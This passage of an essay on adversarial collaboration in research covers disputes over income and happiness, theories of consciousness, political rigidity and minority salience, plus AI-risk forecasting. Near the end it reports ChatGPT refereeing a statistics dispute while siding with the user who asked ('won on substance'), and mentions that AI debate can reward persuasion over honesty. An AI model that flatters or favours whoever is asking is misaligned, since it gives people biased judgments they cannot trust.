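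An outsider, Bennedsen (2024), soon questioned the $100,000 threshold that both sides had accepted. *Income and emotional well-being* reanalysed the same data without fixing the threshold in advance, and the best-fitting break was somewhere between $175,000 and $250,000. Above about $200,000, well-being was flat at every level of happiness, including among the happiest people.

If that is right, there is a general plateau after all, at a much higher income than Kahneman and Deaton thought. The evidence isn't strong, though, because only about 9% of the sample earned more than $200,000 and the dataset sorts them into three income brackets, so a modest rise would be easy to miss. Bennedsen also calls for more research before anyone draws a definite conclusion.

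The $100,000 threshold was a sensible choice for testing whether the old plateau existed in the new data, but a poor one for finding where happiness levels off, if it does. Two economists who draw up a rubric together could likewise share an assumption that neither has any reason to challenge.

The settlement also left open what policymakers should do about income. Benefit-cost analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, and some economists want it to count a dollar for a poor person as worth more than a dollar for a rich one. Capra and Kniesner (2025), in *Daniel Kahneman's Underappreciated Last Published Paper*, argue that the 2023 findings undercut this proposal, because well-being keeps rising at high incomes, and that redistribution is better left to taxes and transfers.

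Someone who favours the proposal could cite the same findings. On a logarithmic scale, an increase from $20,000 to $40,000 is associated with the same gain in happiness as one from $200,000 to $400,000, and it takes a tenth of the money. The slope for the rich would have to be ten times as steep to offset this difference. Killingsworth and colleagues also note that their findings are associations, so they don't establish how much happier a transfer would make anyone. The policy dispute continued with better data after the factual one was mostly settled.

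### When a joint test can settle a dispute

In each case, both sides had data, and the data conflicted on a question of fact. Latham and Erez didn't disagree about whether performance was desirable, and Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed on what they were trying to measure. Each conflict also had a hidden condition behind it. Whether participation helped depended on the tone of the instructions, and whether income stopped mattering depended on where a person ranked in happiness.

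The two sides can agree much more easily when there is a hidden condition, since each can be right about its own results. But nobody can know beforehand that one exists, and people may think they have found one when there is none. The fillers in the Linda experiments looked like a hidden condition until the 2021 replication.

The method's success also depends on the people involved. Drawing on the 1988 article, SIOP's retrospective lists a willingness to be wrong, curiosity about why the results differ, a mediator whom both sides trust, and no personal dislike. *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship*, a guide from Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, says the method works best on empirical questions and is likely to do less well when people disagree about values or about what counts as evidence. The guide suggests that even then it may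 be possible to separate out a factual claim that both sides care about.

Few disputes over policy advice are likely to meet all these conditions as they stand, but many contain a part that does. In the rent memo example, one economist might cite a city where a cap reduced the supply of housing, and the other a city where it didn't. They could then list the differences, as Latham and Erez did. Perhaps one cap covered new buildings and the other exempted them, or one study followed landlords for two years and the other for ten. If exempting new buildings explained the contradiction, the council would learn something about how to write a cap, and neither economist would have to recant.

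They would not learn from such a discovery how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a future tenant's chance of finding a flat, or what a cap would have done in this particular city.

However, the memo's two ratings, 8 and 4, are also conflicting results, and the economists could investigate them in the same way. Before arguing about rent control, they could compare how they rated the memo, including whether each of them checked its sources, took "quality" to mean accuracy or usefulness to the council, and read the recommendation before the analysis. The council could then ask other raters, with a similar mix of opinions on rent control, to follow one economist's procedure or the other's. This test needs no answer key because it only measures whether the procedure changes the score. If it does, the council can set one procedure for all raters. If supporters and opponents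 of rent control remain four points apart under identical instructions, their prior beliefs become a more likely explanation.

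## Two theories of consciousness tested against each other

The disputes about goals and income each concerned one question on which two sets of data conflicted. Theories of consciousness are harder to compare because they make different assumptions and often try to explain different things, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth points out in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025). Supporters of two leading theories still met in Seattle in 2018 to plan a joint test, and Kahneman advised the project. Their group, the Cogitate consortium, took seven years to publish its first results in a journal, even though Kahneman's rule was to work quickly.

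Stanislas Dehaene and others developed global neuronal workspace theory. On this view, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading part in this network. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT) by starting from features of experience, such as its unity, and asking what kind of physical system could have them. His answer is a network whose parts influence one another so thoroughly that it can't be described as a set of separate pieces. He and his colleagues think the best candidate in the human brain is a "hot zone" towards the back.

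### What the two sides agreed

Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who were committed to neither theory, led the project. Dehaene represented workspace theory, and Tononi, Melanie Boly and Christof Koch represented IIT. The two sides preregistered the design, the predictions, and what different combinations of results would mean for each theory, as set out in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The team deliberately left the details of the analysis open, planning to work them out on one part of the data, lock them, and then apply them to the rest.

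Neutral teams were supposed to collect and analyse the data, but the separation wasn't perfect. ARC-COGITATE's published list of contributions includes Boly as a principal investigator at the Wisconsin site, which recorded from patients.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in Nature. The 256 participants watched a stream of faces, objects, letters and made-up letter shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and facing left, right or forwards. They pressed a button whenever they saw one of two targets, which in some blocks were a particular face and a particular object. Letters were irrelevant to the task in those blocks, so the brain's response to a letter probably reflected seeing it rather than deciding whether to press.

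Researchers scanned 120 participants with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Every image was easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on a faint image.

### Predictions and results

The theories differed on where the brain holds information about what a person sees, what the brain does while an image stays on screen, and which brain areas synchronise.

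| Prediction | What would count against it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace: the prefrontal cortex carries the content of experience | Researchers can't read both the kind of image and its orientation from prefrontal activity | Kind of image, yes; orientation, only a faint trace in MEG |
| IIT: the back of the brain carries the content | Adding prefrontal activity makes the readings more accurate | No improvement |
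| Workspace: the prefrontal cortex ignites when an image appears and again when it disappears | Either burst is missing | A burst at the start, none at the end |
| IIT: activity at the back lasts as long as the image does | No lasting activity, or no lasting information about the image | Both lasted, though few electrodes showed it |
| Workspace: the prefrontal cortex briefly synchronises with areas specialised for faces or objects | No such synchrony 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the image appears | Not on the registered measure, but present on another |
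| IIT: those specialised areas stay synchronised with early visual areas | No lasting synchrony | Brief synchrony only |

To find out where the content was, the researchers trained a program to guess from brain activity what a person was looking at. Using implanted electrodes, the program distinguished faces from objects more than 95% of the time from activity in the back of the brain and about 70% of the time from the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50% by chance. It identified the direction a face was turned with about 95% accuracy from the back of the brain, but could not tell the direction from the prefrontal electrodes. With MEG, prefrontal accuracy for direction was 35%, compared with 33% by chance, and even that may have been signal leaking from elsewhere. The participants could see which way the faces were turned, so the workspace may broadcast only part of what people experience.

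The missing burst at the end of an image was worse for workspace theory. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when an image appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end. Ten electrodes in visual areas showed both, so the analysis could detect the pattern.

IIT passed the test on duration, although only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image was shown. Of the 53 electrodes that responded more strongly to faces, eight did so. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the face was still there. The agreed rule required lasting activity and information on at least one feature of the image, and the difference between faces and objects met it. IIT would have failed if the rule had required most of the face electrodes to stay active.

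IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. The specialised areas did synchronise with early visual areas, but only briefly and at low frequencies, and most of the effect came from both groups of areas reacting to the same picture. One reason for caution is that only 12 electrodes were in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues didn't name a winner. They had agreed in advance that some predictions mattered more than others, but they had no formal method for combining the results across predictions and types of recording, so each side could combine them in its own way. They wrote that the field urgently needs such a method.

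### How each side did the sum

Melloni presented the findings in New York in June 2023, with Dehaene and Boly on stage. "I'm quite happy with it," Dehaene said, while Boly concluded that "the results confirm the predictions of I.I.T.", according to The New York Times (2023). All the researchers had agreed beforehand to accept the results, whatever they were, according to *Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025). They did so in the sense that Dehaene, Tononi, Boly and Koch all signed the Nature paper. It follows Kahneman's fifth rule by giving the neutral team's account and letting each side add its own discussion.

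Tononi, Boly and Koch wrote that the results supported IIT's overall claim that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness and that neither the prefrontal cortex nor broadcasting is necessary. They granted that the synchrony prediction had failed. They thought the shortage of electrodes in early visual areas quite possibly explained the failure, and suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. They also objected that the analysis included electrodes the registered plan would have excluded.

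The shortage of electrodes is a fair objection, and the neutral team raised it too. The objection about electrode selection is weaker, because Ferrante and colleagues got similar results from a stricter set, though their set was perhaps not as strict as the IIT side wanted.

The overall claim goes further than the data. The researchers recorded brain activity but never switched any of it off, so they couldn't show that people would still see faces without a working prefrontal cortex. The IIT side also listed the content result as support, although the registration had classed that prediction as non-critical for IIT. Since a failure would have done little to weaken the theory, the success should count as only weak support.

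The workspace side's reply is *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. It lists several predictions as confirmed, including a burst of brain activity after an image appears, whether or not the image matters to the task. It also argues that, because every image was visible, the study couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

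This point has some merit. The protocol included a second experiment to test that difference, in which people play a video game and often fail to notice faces in the background. The consortium was still finalising it when the Nature paper came out. But Dehaene had also endorsed the experiment with visible images, and Melloni and colleagues had described decoding clearly visible images as that experiment's most critical test of workspace theory.

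Two details of the reply also seem inconsistent with the registration. The reply gives the predicted window for ignition as 200 to 800 milliseconds, three times as long as the registered window of 300 to 500, though the wider window may come from earlier statements of the theory. It also lists synchrony between sensory and prefrontal areas as a success, but the registered measure supported neither theory, and the encouraging result came from an exploratory measure.

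Whether the missing second burst counted against workspace theory was open to dispute from the start. One passage of the protocol says the theory predicts ignition after an image appears "and possibly also during stimulus offset". Another says the second burst depends on the person consciously noticing that the image has gone, but nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed. The pass-or-fail criteria in the Nature paper include neither qualification. Whether a result counts as a failure can later depend on a word like "possibly" that seemed harmless during the negotiations.

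Some of this resembles the "15 IQ point" effect that Kahneman joked about, but both sides' main excuses can be checked. If electrodes were the problem for IIT, denser recordings should reveal the lasting synchrony. For workspace theory, the check is the video game. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, whose co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache. Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as "a key prediction" of workspace theory in a Collège de France lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, which is consistent with the Nature results as far as the first burst goes.

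Koch did concede a bet in New York. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that science would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he handed over a bottle on stage. Conceding was probably easier because the bet had a deadline and losing it didn't require him to give up IIT.

### The "pseudoscience" letter

The agreement bound only members of the consortium, and the loudest objections came from outside it. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for Nature in July 2023 and judged that it didn't test the theories "in a meaningful way". One complaint was that the consortium hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. Mudrik disagrees. In *COGITATE* (2025), an article by the project's funder, Templeton World Charity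 Foundation, Mudrik counts a list of specific brain areas among the project's achievements, and says that having to specify each theory's predictions was progress even before anyone collected data.

In September 2023, Lau and others published an open letter with 124 signatories that called IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and that IIT has implications well beyond the human brain. If any system that integrates information is conscious, plants might be at least slightly conscious. The signatories said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation, and they restated their case in Nature Neuroscience in March 2025. Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new commentary was an attempt at damage control.

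Seth, who supports neither side, thought the charge of pseudoscience was unwarranted but also found fault with IIT's defence. That seems about right. IIT's supporters committed to a prediction, neutral laboratories tested it, and the supporters admitted in print that it had failed. People defending a pseudoscience don't usually do this. IIT's implausible implication about plants is a reason to doubt the theory, but it doesn't make it unscientific.

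The complaint about fundamental claims is much stronger, and the consortium had largely conceded it. Ferrante and colleagues write that the mathematical or computational core of either theory can't easily be tested directly, so they tested proposals about where in the brain each mechanism might be located. A theorist whose prediction fails can propose a different location and keep the core. This problem applies equally to workspace theory, so it doesn't justify singling out IIT.

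The psychologist Joel Snyder, one of the critics, added that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues accept this for several of the predictions. Some rival theories, for example, also hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of what people see, so the failure to find orientation there counts against them too. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the two theories.

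### How a fair test can end up peripheral

A second collaboration, INTREPID, has tried to explain why this happens. It compares IIT with two other theories, one of them active inference, in which perception depends on looking or attending to reduce uncertainty. Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, point out that a joint experiment has to give every theory something to predict. An experiment that tests a central claim of one theory may have little to do with another, whose supporters then need extra assumptions to make any prediction and have little confidence in the one they make. Looking for a test that suits everyone can also lead to a compromise on something peripheral to all the theories, such as a particular response in the brain.

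For example, in Robinson and colleagues' own experiment, a moving pattern can make a stationary spot vanish from awareness while it is still on the screen. In one condition, people move their eyes to the spot's location. In the other, they keep their eyes still, and the researchers move the display so that the eye receives the same input. Supporters of active inference confidently predict that the spot will return to awareness sooner when people move their eyes. The other two theories allow for the same result or for no difference.

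Suppose supporters of active inference are 90% sure of the earlier return, while supporters of IIT are 60% sure. Someone who starts with even odds on the two theories should raise their confidence in active inference to 60% if the prediction comes true (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)) and lower it to 20% if it fails (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)). The experiment could therefore count heavily against active inference but only slightly against IIT.

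INTREPID addresses this by running several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and having the theorists register their confidence in each prediction. A Bayesian analysis then combines the results with those confidence ratings, and Robinson and colleagues ask people to wait for it before judging the outcome. The method also deals with hedging, because a theorist who gives every prediction 50% loses little when one fails but also gains little when one succeeds. It still can't make a peripheral experiment central, and it depends on the theorists reporting their confidence honestly.

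Cogitate had less protection against this problem. Seth thinks it is a pity that the core claims were not tested, but also "a necessary cost of making the theories comparable at all".

The economists with the rent memo could easily run into the same problem. Each would object to criteria that seemed to favour the other, and the rubric might end up covering accurate citations, correct arithmetic and clear writing. If both then gave the memo a 9, the old gap between 8 and 4 would disappear, but only because the rubric no longer covered what they disagree about, which is how likely a cap is to cut supply and how much a sitting tenant's security is worth. A council would be wrong to take the two 9s as agreement that the memo was sound.

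Before anyone sees the memo, the council could check for this problem by asking each economist which criteria would make them less willing to rely on the memo's recommendation if the memo scored badly on them. If neither economist names a criterion, the rubric covers only peripheral matters. Following INTREPID, each could then add a criterion they consider central, even if the other thinks it matters little. One might ask for an estimate of how many rented homes a cap would remove, and the other for how many tenants would have to move without a cap. Both economists would score both criteria, and the council would see those scores separately from the total.

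The wording of such criteria matters as much as their subject. If the rubric only requires the memo to "consider existing tenants", a single sentence could satisfy it, just as 25 electrodes out of 657 were enough to meet the criterion for IIT.

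## Political rigidity, minority salience and a survey of adversaries

Most of the collaborations described so far depended on two people who disagreed happening to be willing to work together. The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania to arrange such work more deliberately. According to its *Announcements* page, the project also gives awards to pairs of early-career researchers, including one for a joint study of a disputed model of implicit bias. Clark hopes the disputants will "ideally, become friends", according to the introduction to an exchange between Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*. Tetlock also helped apply the method to forecasts of AI risk.

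### Whether conservatives are more rigid

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals do. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together researchers who had published in support of three different answers.

The rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis is that conservatism is associated with inflexible thinking and a need for certainty. Supporters of the symmetry thesis reply that people everywhere depend on their groups and resist information that threatens them, so neither the left nor the right should be more rigid overall. The rigidity-of-extremes hypothesis is that people at both ends of the political spectrum are more rigid than people in the middle. The first two contradict each other, but the third could be true alongside either.

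Part of the trouble was the word "rigid". A well-known 2003 defence of the first hypothesis used "rigid" or "rigidity" 23 times without defining either. Some of the usual questionnaires also have political content, so a conservative answer can count as rigid.

The adversaries therefore listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity that other researchers had used. Each adversary independently rated every measure for quality and for whether it was mixed up with ideology, and estimated how strongly it would correlate with conservatism. They then met and dropped any measure that even one of them thought was flawed. Only one measure remained, evidence-based belief updating, which tracks how far people shift a belief towards the evidence they have just read and counts those who shift less as more rigid.

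They also needed fair claims to test people on. In a pretest, 2,012 Americans rated the accuracy of claims from 26 opposed pairs and the credibility of sources ranging from Johns Hopkins University to the quarterback Peyton Manning. The adversaries looked for pairs in which one claim appealed more to liberals and the other to conservatives, and for sources that both groups trusted about equally. One chosen pair set the claim that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents against the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors.

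Pairing the partisan claims balanced the test without making it so neutral that it covered nothing either side cared about. The economists rating the rent memo could likewise pair a criterion on lost housing with one on displaced tenants instead of removing both.

In the main studies, each participant saw one claim from each pair and rated its accuracy from 0 to 100. They then read that university research supported the claim and rated it again. The score was the second rating minus the first. The first study had 2,455 participants. The second had 3,726, including extra people from the far left and far right, and presented the evidence as a blog post instead of a single sentence. A moderator who had not helped design the studies ran the analysis.

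Most people moved towards the evidence. Liberals moved by an average of 20.4 points and conservatives by 17.7 in the first study, and by 14.7 and 12.8 in the second. The gap between the groups is tiny, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in each study. Bowes and colleagues give an overall figure of 0.05, which is probably lower because it pools the raw scores. The second study had a larger share of liberals and smaller movements in both groups, so pooling lowers the liberal average.

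The adversaries also looked at several kinds of conservatism and extremism. In the two studies combined, an increase of one standard deviation in each went with these changes in how far people moved:

| Measure | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Calls themselves conservative in general | −0.95 |
| Calls themselves conservative on social issues | −1.04 |
| Calls themselves conservative on economic issues | −0.63 |
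| Has conservative feelings about specific social topics | +0.15 (not significant) |
| Has conservative feelings about specific economic topics | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Is extreme in general, in either direction | −1.53 |
| Is extreme on social issues | −1.03 |
| Is extreme on economic issues | −1.34 |

The table shows that the result depends on how researchers measure people's politics, hence the paper's subtitle, "The answer depends on the question". Conservatives are slightly more rigid when researchers ask people how conservative they are, but there is no difference when researchers infer their politics from their views on abortion, patriotism and ten other topics. Extremism has a slightly larger effect than conservatism. The far right was usually the most rigid group, but on economic topics the far left was.

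### How both camps could claim the result

The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of all these effects. They also agreed that moderates were the least rigid and that, if any group stood out, it was the far right. But they accepted that supporters of both the rigidity-of-the-right hypothesis and the symmetry thesis could still read the results as reasonably strong support for their own view.

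This was possible because they had chosen not to set a minimum effect size, and planned instead to decide together afterwards whether the results were meaningful. They thought any cut-off would be arbitrary, and that earlier studies offered no good benchmark because they had mostly used measures the team had rejected.

Those are fair reasons, but the decision made a stalemate likely. The symmetry thesis predicts no difference, and a study of 6,181 people can detect a difference too small to matter. If the result is small but statistically significant, both sides can claim support, one citing its significance and the other its size.

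Participants rated their own politics from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 (extremely conservative). On the straight-line estimate, someone at 100 moved about 3 points less than someone at 0, with a margin of error from 1 to 5 points. The symmetry side would have won this comparison if the adversaries had agreed beforehand that a gap under 10 points counted as no difference, while the other side would have won if they had agreed that any reliable gap counted. Either rule would have been somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could have chosen it to suit the result.

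A more recent collaboration, with Clark and Tetlock again among the authors, ended similarly. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, tested whether measures of automatic racial attitudes predict discrimination in laboratory tasks. Among 2,114 White Americans, self-reported attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in behaviour, and the indirect measures explained about another 2.5%. Axt and colleagues write that the findings allow both "relatively optimistic and pessimistic interpretations".

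Anyone who tests a rubric for AI advice could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the economists' scores for the rent memo are four points apart without a rubric and three points apart with one. Supporters of rubrics will call this progress, while critics will say the raters still disagree. The council could avoid that argument by deciding in advance how small the gap must be before it relies on the average.

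The measure that survived the vetoes also has a problem. It would score people as very open-minded for believing whatever a university has supposedly found, and as rigid for reasonably wanting more than one sentence of evidence. Nobody knows how much a sensible person should have changed their view. Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that people who already agreed with a claim had little room to agree more, and that others may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

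Giving every adversary a veto over the measures produced one they all trusted, but it tests only one kind of rigidity. Bowes and colleagues say other measures would almost certainly give different results. They suggest some of the larger effects in earlier research came from measures with ideology built into them. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the rejected measures alongside their own.

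### AI as the organiser of a dispute

In the rigidity project, people listed measures and argued over them, which was slow work. A newer collaboration, on a dispute about how people see crowds, used large language models for some of that work.

In 2022, Rasha Kardosh and colleagues reported in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) that people overestimate how many faces in a display belong to a minority. People also overestimate the share of blue marbles among mostly red ones, but the effect with faces seemed to be partly social. When Black faces made up 25% of a display, White American participants overestimated their share by more than they overestimated that of White faces at the same 25%. Kardosh's team concluded that a group's minority status in society makes its members stand out even more.

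Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals*, proposed instead that the result came from the white background behind the faces, which makes darker faces easier to pick out. They repeated the experiment with 199 people, using both white and black backgrounds, and found that the pattern depended on the background. They then replaced the faces with light and dark grey discs, which have no social meaning, and found the same pattern in 195 people.

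Kardosh's team replied with their own replication, and the two sides were left with conflicting explanations. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) still cited the original finding as evidence against a third explanation, that people who are unsure of a group's size shift their guess towards what they think is typical for a minority. They pointed out that when 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. A shift towards a typical minority size, which is below 50%, can't produce that. This is a good argument against that explanation, but it doesn't address the brightness of the faces.

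Barbara Mellers, the arbiter in the Linda and income disputes, then worked with both camps on a joint test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the team used language models to prepare it. The models extracted and organised each side's claims, which helped the team find the central disagreements. The models also drafted experiments to test those claims. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and preregistered both.

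The experiments varied which group was the minority in the display and which was the minority where the participants lived. This separates the two explanations. Suppose 25% of the faces in a display are White. If only brightness matters, the average estimate should be the same wherever the participants live. If social surroundings matter too, it should be higher among people from places where White people are a minority.

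People overestimated how many minority faces they saw, and more so when that group was also a minority in their own community. This is what Kardosh's side had claimed. Brightness alone can't explain the larger overestimate, because a face is equally bright for participants from either kind of community. Gayet and colleagues could still be right that brightness also distorts the estimates. People from different communities may also differ in other ways, such as how used they are to seeing each group's faces.

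When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. Convergence is weaker than agreement, since people can move closer together and still disagree, but it is a clearer outcome than the rigidity study's. One likely reason is that the camps disagreed about whether an effect existed at all, which the experiments could settle without anyone having to decide how large an effect must be to matter. Asking people for their confidence in specific hypotheses may also pick up small changes of mind that they wouldn't volunteer in a discussion section.

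It isn't clear how much the AI contributed. Mellers and colleagues say they did not compare AI-assisted collaboration with the traditional kind or with other ways of resolving disputes. The project also had an unusually experienced arbiter and two camps willing to cooperate, so it might have gone just as well without the models. A proper comparison would need several similar disputes, some organised with AI and some without, and such disputes are hard to find.

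Mellers and colleagues also suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer, which is useful because people are more likely to stay in a process they trust. But a model could summarise one side's argument better than the other's, perhaps because that side has published more. Letting both camps correct the drafts is a sensible precaution.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose giving AI a larger role by having AI agents that disagree work out the answer together. They object to AI debate because it rewards a model for persuading the judge, which is not always the same as being honest.

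*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents replace the adversaries. Each agent defends a theory paired with one or more computer models of how people think. The system finds where the predictions of those computer models differ, and the agents propose experiments on those points. Once the predictions are recorded and the results are in, the system updates the probability of each theory. The agents then interpret the results, criticise their rivals, and may revise their own secondary assumptions.

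That last step lets the agents escape an unfavorable result, as Kahneman and Treisman each did when the other's predictions came true. So far, the experiments are simulations in which a known model generates the results. The researchers can therefore check whether the system picks the right theory, but no such check exists for a memo on rent control.

A council could still have an AI draft a list of the points its two economists disagree on. If the same model had written the memo, it might describe the dispute in a way that made its own recommendation look sensible. Both economists should therefore be able to add and remove points, as the camps in the face experiments could change the drafts.

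### What 29 adversaries reported

Most accounts of adversarial collaboration come from people describing their own project. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked participants from many projects the same questions. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, including those on goal setting, the Linda problem and consciousness. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects took part, most by questionnaire and the rest by interview. Three had been arbiters.

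About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in this last group said each theory had evolved a little, and one objected that scientists' prior beliefs "are not relevant for science". Another participant thought people rarely change their minds but "just open them a little wider".

The questionnaire asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so a yes could refer to the opponent, and the 34% is not necessarily the share of adversaries who changed their own minds. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved closer to the participant's position. Five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

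Participants often said that the results favoured their own position, but none said that the results favoured their opponent's. If the participants who claimed support were right, some of their opponents should have noticed. Isch and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: those opponents may not have replied to the survey, these projects may seldom produce a clear winner, and biased reasoning may persist even in a carefully controlled collaboration. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody measured participants' beliefs before their projects began.

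Most participants found adversarial collaboration harder than an ordinary project but thought the work was better in quality, and none thought it was worse. When asked about personal conflict, they most often said there had been none. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, though nine of them only under the right conditions.

These figures probably make the method look better than it is. Every respondent had finished or nearly finished a project, and nobody who had abandoned one replied. The answers are also self-reports, and Clark and Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey article, run a project that promotes the method.

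The arbiters' remarks are more useful in one respect, because arbiters can see what each team would have done without the other. They reported that the teams would have made very different choices and reached confident, contradictory results. One adversary came to believe that many experiments are designed in ways that tend to support an argument, and now trusted the published literature less.

### Choosing adversaries and arbiters

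Participants most often advised choosing the adversary carefully. They recommended people who respect the other side's work, can admit to being wrong and have a similar idea of what good science is. They also suggested including junior researchers, who usually have less invested in a theory and can do much of the analysis. Seniority can also cause trouble, as it did for one participant who was anxious at the start because the colleague who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished".

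The adversaries who are easiest to work with may not be the ones whose agreement would persuade anybody else, as the consciousness researchers discovered when outsiders rejected their test. Isch and colleagues suggest that if a theory's main supporters refuse to take part, their less prominent collaborators could take their place. This would get the test done, but the main supporters could more easily disown a result they disliked.

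A council choosing two economists faces the same trade-off. It could ask well-known supporters and opponents of rent control to suggest names, then choose from each list someone the other side is willing to work with.

Participants wanted an arbiter who stays calm in a crisis. Arbiters in the survey described stopping meetings when tempers rose, moving the two sides into separate email threads to negotiate, and chasing busy people for their contributions. One arbiter analysed the data and wrote up the results without knowing which experimental condition was which, so her preferences couldn't influence the analysis. Similarly, a clerk could remove the economists' names from their scores before anyone compares the scores.

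Participants also recommended writing nearly everything down, including what each person would believe if a given result came in. Some treated the initial agreement almost as a contract, and one team had agreed to publish whichever side's model the results supported. Isch and colleagues recommend combining the method with registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its methods before anyone collects the data. This removes the temptation to exaggerate a modest finding to get it published.

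### Whether a collaboration should name a winner

In January 2026, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argued in *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations*, a post on his blog Replication Index, that the few existing collaborations show that the method does not overcome human bias. He wrote that their discussion sections are often indecisive and that the two sides agree only that "more research is needed". He wants psychologists to declare a winner so that the field can move on.

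Isch and colleagues had defended the opposite view seven months earlier. They argued that many theories in social science are true in some circumstances and false in others, so a collaboration succeeds if it shows where each theory holds. They called it a misconception that the aim is to find a winner.

The disputes over goal setting and over income both support the argument made by Isch and colleagues. Naming either Latham or Erez the winner would have hidden the most useful finding, that the tone of the instructions mattered. But the same argument can be used to excuse almost any result, because two adversaries who never say what would count against them can always conclude that both were partly right. Isch and colleagues accept that some theories are simply wrong and that adversarial collaboration ought to expose them, but none of their participants reported that only their own theory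 had been shown to be wrong.

Schimmack's complaint fits the rigidity study well but the face experiments less well, since those produced a fairly clear result and the camps' views moved closer together.

A reasonable compromise is to judge predictions instead of theories. Adversaries can agree in advance what would make each prediction pass or fail, then report every result without combining them to pick a winning theory. The consciousness researchers did roughly this. It also suits the rent memo, because the council needs to know whether the memo's estimate of lost housing is sound enough to use, not which economist is right about rent control in general. The economists can agree on a pass mark for that estimate.

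Schimmack proposes using AI as a referee, because an AI "does not care about the outcome of the game". His example was his dispute with the biostatistician Erik van Zwet about z-curve, a method Schimmack helped develop to estimate how many unfavourable results researchers have left unpublished and how many published findings may be false. Van Zwet had presented simulations in which the method gave misleading answers, and Schimmack replied that those cases were unrealistic. He asked ChatGPT to referee the exchange, and it produced a mock football report in which Schimmack won 5–4.

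He called this only a little demonstration, and said the score mattered less than the balance of the report. It is not convincing as a demonstration of neutrality. ChatGPT addressed Schimmack as "you", wrote that he had "won on substance" and advised him to bring any new simulations from van Zwet "here first". One of his five goals was for a comment somebody else wrote, and without it the match would have been a draw. The two men had not agreed beforehand on what would earn a goal.

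An AI may have no career at stake in a dispute, but it can still favour the person who is asking. To test for this, the two men could agree on the scoring rules, then each submit the same exchange from his own account and ask for a score. If the AI scored each man higher when he was the one asking, it would be useless as a referee.

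## Forecasters and AI experts on the risk of catastrophe

Tetlock also helped run an adversarial collaboration on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. No experiment can settle this question, and people who disagree about it have to act decades before they learn who was right. The participants therefore looked for earlier events that should change someone's mind, and quantified how much each one should.

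The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran a tournament on risks to humanity in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't had time to absorb the arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the smaller, more intensive project that FRI ran as a follow-up in April and May 2023.

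### Eight weeks of argument

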